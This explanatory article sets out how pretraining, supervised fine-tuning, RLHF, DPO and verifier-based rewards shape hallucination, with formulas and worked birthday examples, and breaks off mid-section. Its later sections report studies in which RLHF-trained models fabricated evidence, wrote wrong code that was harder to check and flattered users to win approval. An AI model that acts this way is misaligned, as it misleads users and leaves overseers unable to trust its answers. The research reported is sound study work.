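# Training language models for plausibility, user approval and verified facts

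## What each training objective rewards

Large language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Sometimes they hallucinate, which means they present a plausible but false statement as fact, as fluently as anything else they write. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn. The model could have abstained, meaning declined to answer or said that it did not know, but it gave a date each time.

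Training strongly affects how readily a model guesses. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve a score. The formula for that score is the training objective. Chatbots typically go through next-token prediction on a very large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then preference optimisation, which moves the model towards responses that people choose over others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) adds a newer stage, in which the reward comes from a check of correctness that the older stages lack.

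### Next-token prediction

The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to existing text. Its usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text, $p$ is the distribution the training text comes from, $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the loss splits into one term per token, $-\log \hat p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever came next in the text.

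The pretraining loss does not refer to truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text carries no true/false labels, only examples of fluent language. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the text, errors included. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good assistant should recognise the misconception without asserting it, but a model that perfectly matched those people's writing would assert it in roughly half of its answers on the subject.

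Matching frequencies makes a model more reliable in one sense, calibration, which is agreement between stated or implied confidence and the actual rate of being correct. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Kalai and colleagues show that the cross-entropy loss pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration, and they prove that a model calibrated in this way will make some false statements about patternless facts. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be well calibrated over the year, but the forecast is little help in deciding whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

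### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models name the right president, but their answers differ in form.

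Supervised fine-tuning starts this change with the same loss as before, now on prompts that developers have paired with wanted responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The prompt is $x$, the wanted response is $y$, its token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. (The $\pi$ stands for "policy", the term used when a model's text is treated as an action.) *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the pattern for ChatGPT. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other models.

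The loss measures how closely the model matches the demonstration. If the demonstrations are true, the model has true text to imitate. But the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to each of the demonstrator's tokens, so it penalizes a wrong digit in a date no more than a wrong adjective.

### Reward models and RLHF

It is often easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which then scores new responses in place of a person. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions that people give inconsistent scores when they rate answers one by one, a problem that comparisons also help with.

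For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs. The reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one that the rater rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the single number that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of comparisons, this is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 1 means 73%.

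When a reward model is trained on comparisons between responses, its loss depends only on the differences between their scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of zero doesn't mark the point where answers become acceptable, let alone true. Even if every response to a question is false, one of them still gets the highest score.

The raters and their instructions determine what the score measures. When Ouyang and colleagues collected data to train the reward model, they asked raters to consider truthfulness but to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what they ultimately cared about. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the training target is noisy even for helpfulness.

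With the reward model in place, developers train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, the prompts come from $\mathcal{D}$ and the model writes the responses. The expected reward is the average score of those responses. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the model moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting model, which is usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty, which keeps the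 model closer to its starting point even when moving away would increase the reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. It also preserves some variety in the answers.

According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, training for user approval uses the same gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) as the cross-entropy loss, except that each generated response is weighted by its reward. The model still learns to make certain text more probable, but it now generates that text itself, and the weights come from predicted approval.

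Rafailov and colleagues write out the model that would maximise the objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The other factors are the response's initial probability and how highly the reward model scores it. Being true makes a response more probable only if it raises one of these two factors.

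### Direct preference optimisation

The same equation gives a shortcut. Solved for the reward, it becomes $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two responses to one prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and what is left can go straight into the reward model's loss. The result is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

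$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x, y_w) - g_\theta(x, y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over the comparisons in $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of response $y$ relative to the starting model. The objective rewards the model for increasing the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a stronger push when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. Developers don't need a separate reward model or new responses during training.

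DPO is simpler than RLHF but has the same optimum under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Like RLHF, it doesn't take into account why a response was preferred, so a charmed reader's ranking enters the formula in the same way as a fact-checker's. DPO can therefore also train a model for factual accuracy if someone ranks the responses in each pair by that standard.

### Rewards from a verifier

A verifier checks a response against a reference answer, retrieved evidence or another source of truth, and returns a score. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective as the expected value of a reward that is either 0 or 1, minus the usual KL penalty. In mathematics, the verifier may compare a result with the known answer,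 and in programming, it may run the code against tests. Facts about the world are rarely so easy to check, and the reward can be no more accurate than the source used to check them.

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with an average. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original experiments), each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

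$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less so. In practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. GRPO does not require a verifier. *DeepSeekMath* itself used it with a trained reward model, and whether the numbers $r_i$ record approval or correctness is a separate choice.

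### Probable, pleasing and true

A statement can be probable as text, pleasing to a reader, or true, and it can easily have one of these properties without another. A popular misconception is false but highly probable as text. A model may give a very low probability to the true birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary. A correction of the user's mistake is true but may be unwelcome. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that RLHF fosters sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and that this is most dangerous when a researcher wants criticism.

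Ouyang and colleagues observe that judging a model's honesty would mean comparing what it states with what it "believes", and that they had no way to determine the latter. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the statements were correct. A verifier that checks answers cannot measure honesty either, because it gives full marks to a lucky guess.

### One birthday under every objective

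Suppose a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right.

Pretraining does not directly compare guessing with abstaining. A calibrated model gives the date a probability of about 0.3. If that date then appears in a training text, the loss on it is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$, and the update makes the date more probable. "I don't know" becomes more probable only to the extent that people write those words in such places, and biographies presumably seldom do. Supervised fine-tuning rewards whatever the demonstrator wrote, whether a date or an abstention, so the model can be rewarded for abstaining whether or not it could have answered.

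For preference optimisation, suppose that a rater who cannot check the date prefers it to "I don't know" in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The figure is invented for the arithmetic, and raters who looked the date up might well choose differently. Suppose also that the starting model gives each response a probability of one half. The optimal RLHF model then states the date 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 88% if $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than 99.99% if $\beta$ is 0.1. With a small $\beta$, a moderate preference for confident answers therefore makes the model guess almost every time, though the guess is no more likely to be right than before. DPO on the same preferences has the same optimum.

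When a verifier scores plain accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the guess is worth 0.3 on average and "I don't know" is worth 0. Even a random date, with the one chance in 365 from OpenAI's example, scores better on average than abstaining. If an error instead loses one point, the guess is worth $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and abstaining, still worth 0, scores higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) discusses this scheme as "net score". It fits the ranking the paper cites from OpenAI, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one, whereas accuracy scoring treats the last two as equal.

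GRPO carries the difference into the updates. Take two imaginary groups of ten responses. In group A three responses give the right date, five give a wrong one and two abstain. In group B eight are wrong and two abstain. The advantages come out as follows:

| Response | Group A, accuracy | Group A, one point off per error | Group B, accuracy | Group B, one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
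| Right date | +1.53 | +1.38 | none in group | none in group |
| Wrong date | −0.65 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.50 |
| "I don't know" | −0.65 | +0.23 | 0 | +2.00 |

In group A, accuracy scoring makes abstentions less likely by the same amount as wrong dates. With the deduction for errors, abstentions become slightly more likely, though a right date still gets the largest increase. Group B is more likely when the person is truly obscure. In that group, accuracy scoring gives every response the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a critical failure mode of RLVR, because a model that never finds the right answer gets no signal to improve from. A deduction for errors doesn't supply the missing date, but it does discourage the model from inventing one.

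## Why next-token prediction yields false statements

A model that imitates its pretraining text will repeat some of the errors in it. But next-token prediction pushes a model towards false statements even when every training text is true, as Kalai and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and the revised version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Their proof links writing a valid statement to the seemingly easier task of recognising one.

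### From writing statements to recognising them

The proof starts by dividing all plausible texts that a model could write into valid texts, $\mathcal{V}$, and texts with at least one falsehood, $\mathcal{E}$. "I don't know" counts as valid. The model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability of the texts in $\mathcal{E}$. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that never produces an error.

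Kalai and colleagues then set up a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples come from $p$, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each example as valid or not, and guessing at random would get half of them wrong.

Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a text if the text's probability $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. A person's birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the threshold is about 0.27%. If the right date appears often in the training data, the model might give it 90% and each wrong date about 0.03%, so it labels every date correctly. If the date never appears there, the model may give all 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is just below 1/364, it then rejects every date,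 including the right one.

### The lower bound

Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid task. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more wrong responses than right ones. The calibration gap $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that the classifier accepts and the share of text from $p$ that it accepts.

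The factor of 2 holds for both kinds of misclassification. If the classifier accepts an error, the model assigned that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The error appears in the classification task with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Suppose the classifier rejects 20% of the valid text from $p$, which is 10% of the examples in the task. A calibrated model also writes rejected texts about 20% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts and the model writes each rejected one with probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. So nearly all of that 20% must be errors.

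For example, with a misclassification rate of 0.15, one valid birthday against 364 wrong ones, and a calibration gap of 0.02, the error rate is at least $0.30 - 0.003 - 0.02$, or about 0.277. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, the ratio of valid to wrong answers becomes 2/364 and the bound falls slightly, to about 0.275.

The bound can be very tight. The model trained without the birthday misclassifies every valid example, so its misclassification rate is one half. Its calibration gap is zero because the classifier accepts no examples from either source. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364 = 0.99725$, and the actual rate is $364/365 = 0.99726$.

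The result is useful only if pretraining makes $\delta$ small. Suppose the classifier accepts 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's own text. The model could then lower its cross-entropy loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by the same factor, slightly above 1, and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor. At a minimum of the loss, the slope and therefore $\delta$ are zero if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. The preprint also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

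### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 reduces the question of why models err to what makes valid statements hard to recognise. A model can learn the patterns of correct spelling from examples, but birthdays follow no such patterns, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help it recognise another's.

For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training data alone. They assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that the training text gives either this answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the share of the $N$ training examples that contain the only answer to their question. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm then produces a model with

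$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With only 10,000 examples, the last term alone is 0.9 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.0% in the billion-example case, so no lower bound for calibrated models could be much higher.

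The singleton rate matters because of the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample leaves out. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the collection, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%. This works because a butterfly picked at random from the 1,000 belongs to a species missing from the other 999 exactly when it is one of those 50. In the same way, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text estimates how often a question will concern a birthday that never appeared.

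Training cannot depend on an answer that was absent from the data, so in the proof in the supplement to the *Nature* article, the missing birthdays can be treated as if they were chosen after training. On those birthdays the classifier does no better than a coin flip, which is wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 1, so the model's overall error rate is about as large as the share of birthdays missing from the data.

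The calibrated model in the proof memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and errs only on questions whose answers it has not seen. The result therefore does not show that models get once-seen facts wrong. Real models may also forget facts that they saw once, but that would be an additional source of error.

Country capitals appear often in the training text. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so a model could get them all right without violating the bound, and models do rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday may appear in one obituary or nowhere. Models have also been notorious for inventing book and article references, which is harder to explain because authors publicise their work and the same reference often appears many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

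A poor model can also fail on questions that do have a pattern. Older trigram models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". When half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", such a model must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models use much more context but can still fail in other ways. When asked ten times to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", probably in part because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D.

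### What the theorem does not prove

The assumption that the training data are free of errors makes the argument stronger, since errors in the data would presumably lead to more false statements. The version with prompts also assumes that training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. This is unrealistic, but a mismatch would probably also lead to more errors.

A model can avoid errors by being poorly calibrated. Suppose that the training text always states the birthday but a model always answers "I don't know". The model makes no errors, but its calibration gap is 1, so the theorem sets no minimum for its error rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and abstains from all others. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained, and that a well-aligned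 model should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent false statements. The theorem already allows for any number of abstentions, and a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as they appear in the text, which is different from abstaining when it lacks the answer. Later training can teach it to do that, although Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks that score only accuracy discourage abstaining.

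### Tests and refinements of the theory

The once-seen bound extends an earlier result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which did not include prompts or abstentions. Miao and Kearns ran the first controlled test of that earlier result in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows the hallucination rate to be lower than 100% because miscalibration also increased.

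Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned language models on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so the result supports the idea that a less calibrated model can make fewer false statements. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so a replication by a group with no connection to their theory would be valuable.

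Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They use Kalai and Vempala's framework, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. Their answer depends on innovation, the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data.

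Suppose there are at most $K$ facts and $|U|$ unseen statements, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. Each unseen statement is then a fact with probability at most $K/|U|$. With a million facts and a billion unseen statements, this is 0.1%, so a model that can produce anything new has at least a 99.9% chance of being a model that hallucinates. With probability at least 95%, falsehoods make up 98% or more of its new output. Giving up calibration prevents hallucination only if the model also stops writing anything new. The abstaining model above is consistent with this, as long as "I don't know" appears in its training text.

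Das and Srivastava's bound also strengthens the theory because it does not weaken as the training set grows. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes useless once the training set is large enough, which leaves open the possibility that more data could eliminate hallucination. However, when Das and Srivastava express their bound in terms of the facts missing from the data, they have to divide by $K+1$, so with a million facts it guarantees almost nothing.

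The argument that next-token prediction yields false statements depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) drops the assumption and shows that an algorithm that sees only valid strings from an unknown language can eventually generate new valid ones. New output therefore need not be false when the subject has some structure to learn.

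The experiments in *Innovation* don't settle how well its theory describes large models. Das and Srivastava trained small n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews, and the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. But the human and AI judges only decided whether a generated text could be a review, so a "hallucination" was closer to nonsense than to a false claim. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on meaning might reduce hallucination even while a model continues to innovate, and a verifier provides such feedback.

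### Errors about facts the model can recall

The once-seen bound concerns missing knowledge, but a model can also make a mistake about something it answers correctly elsewhere. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Hu and colleagues also asked about that fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model could recall it.

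The error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to think, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both factual questions correctly. Across the eight model settings, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. The models got both questions wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings produced no errors.

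Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations common in pretraining text that outweigh the decisive fact. They found similar mistakes in everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names does not explain the results. Since the training data were not available, the link to word frequencies remains a hypothesis.

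These results are consistent with Theorem 1, which covers every cause of misclassification and applies to pretrained models. But they are evidence against attributing every hallucination to a gap in the training data. The test is limited because it offered no option to abstain and because Gemini helped write the questions, which makes comparisons with Gemini less reliable.

### Repeating what people wrongly believe

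A model learns capital cities easily because its training text repeats them often, and it gets them right because the repeated statements are true. Popular myths are also repeated, so a model can reproduce them because it has learned the text well. Kalai and colleagues leave such errors out of their formal analysis because their theorem assumes that the training text is true, but they list false training text as another cause of false statements.

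TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021, measures how often models repeat human falsehoods of this kind. Developers have since made progress on common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues cite the work on InstructGPT and GPT-4 as evidence that training after pretraining reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

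Well-known myths are probably among the easier errors to correct, because the training text usually contains the correction as well, and later training only has to make the model more likely to give it than the myth. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no correct answer for later training to reinforce. Errors in specialist text may be harder to correct, since fewer people can spot them. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* on medical models' vulnerability to deliberately corrupted training data.

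### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can add to the problem. The people who write demonstrations may know or look up facts that the model never learned. The loss then rewards the model for stating things it can only guess. Several researchers had conjectured that this teaches models to hallucinate, and *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the conjecture.

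Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested the model's knowledge by asking each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classified a fact as "unknown" if none of these answers was right, and 36% of the questions fell into this category. When the model was asked where Benedict is located, for instance, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the correct answer. They divided the known facts into three groups by how reliably the model produced the right answer.

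The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing all the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen.

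A simple equation describes the pattern, with accuracy in percent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two counts cover only the examples the model has learned so far. For a dataset split evenly between known and unknown facts, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the prediction to 36.4%. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. Unknown facts also reduced accuracy on question types absent from the fine-tuning data, though by less.

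The damage is clearest when all of the fine-tuning examples come from one group:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Questions the model reliably knew, best stopping point | Questions the model reliably knew, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
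| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the questions wrong that it had previously answered reliably. Overall accuracy was highest after fine-tuning on facts that the model sometimes got right, rather than on the safest facts, perhaps because this taught the model to recall facts it had learned less firmly.

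In a 2024 experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination. They found that training a model on new facts makes it worse at using facts it had already learned. This fits the conjecture that the model learns to guess, but the new facts could also be displacing old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, presented at COLM 2026, returns to this question and includes a mathematical "forgetting law". The 2024 experiment covered one model and short factual questions, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. In that setting, stopping training early or filtering out the new facts avoided most of the harm.

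## What optimising for human approval does to accuracy

After supervised fine-tuning, most developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. This could reduce false statements, since raters can mark down answers when they notice one, or increase them, if raters reward answers that merely look right. Researchers have found both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether the raters can check what they read.

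### How a small preference grows

Developers usually want correct answers, but correctness is hard to establish. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the reward can stop matching it. An expert with unlimited time could tell whether an answer is correct, but ordinary raters have only minutes, so they rely on shortcuts, miss subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The reward model learns to predict their ratings, including the effects of these shortcuts, and the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

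The formula for the optimal RLHF model gives an idea of how far this can go. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{\,(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

In the earlier birthday example, a reward advantage of 1.0 with $\beta$ at 0.5 raised the confident answer from 50% to 88% by multiplying this ratio by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a cautious, correct answer started at 80%, the same advantage would make the optimal model give the confident, wrong one 65% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

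DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, concludes from this kind of reasoning that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". The essay is a philosophical argument without new data, and this claim is too strong because raters penalise the errors they notice. Truth therefore affects the reward wherever errors are easy to spot. The problem is greatest, and experiments are most useful, where errors are hard to spot.

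### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of about 34.

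The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

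| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the task and reward, and with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than chance. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who agreed blindly with the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

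The evaluators' comments help explain why. The reading model invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. It supported one wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. One program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

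The setting is artificial in several ways. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so the three-minute limit forced the evaluators to skim. The models were also small by current standards. The programming reward used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because they had observed that people check programs in much the same way. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators did with one another (0.63). But it is a very weak verifier, so the programming result is also evidence against relying on automatic checks that cover too little.

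Hurried ratings during training cannot be the whole explanation either, because the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

### Claims that the user cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how RLHF for immediate user satisfaction affects honesty. It used a simulated online shop where the customer could see only the prices and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made with indifference to truth.

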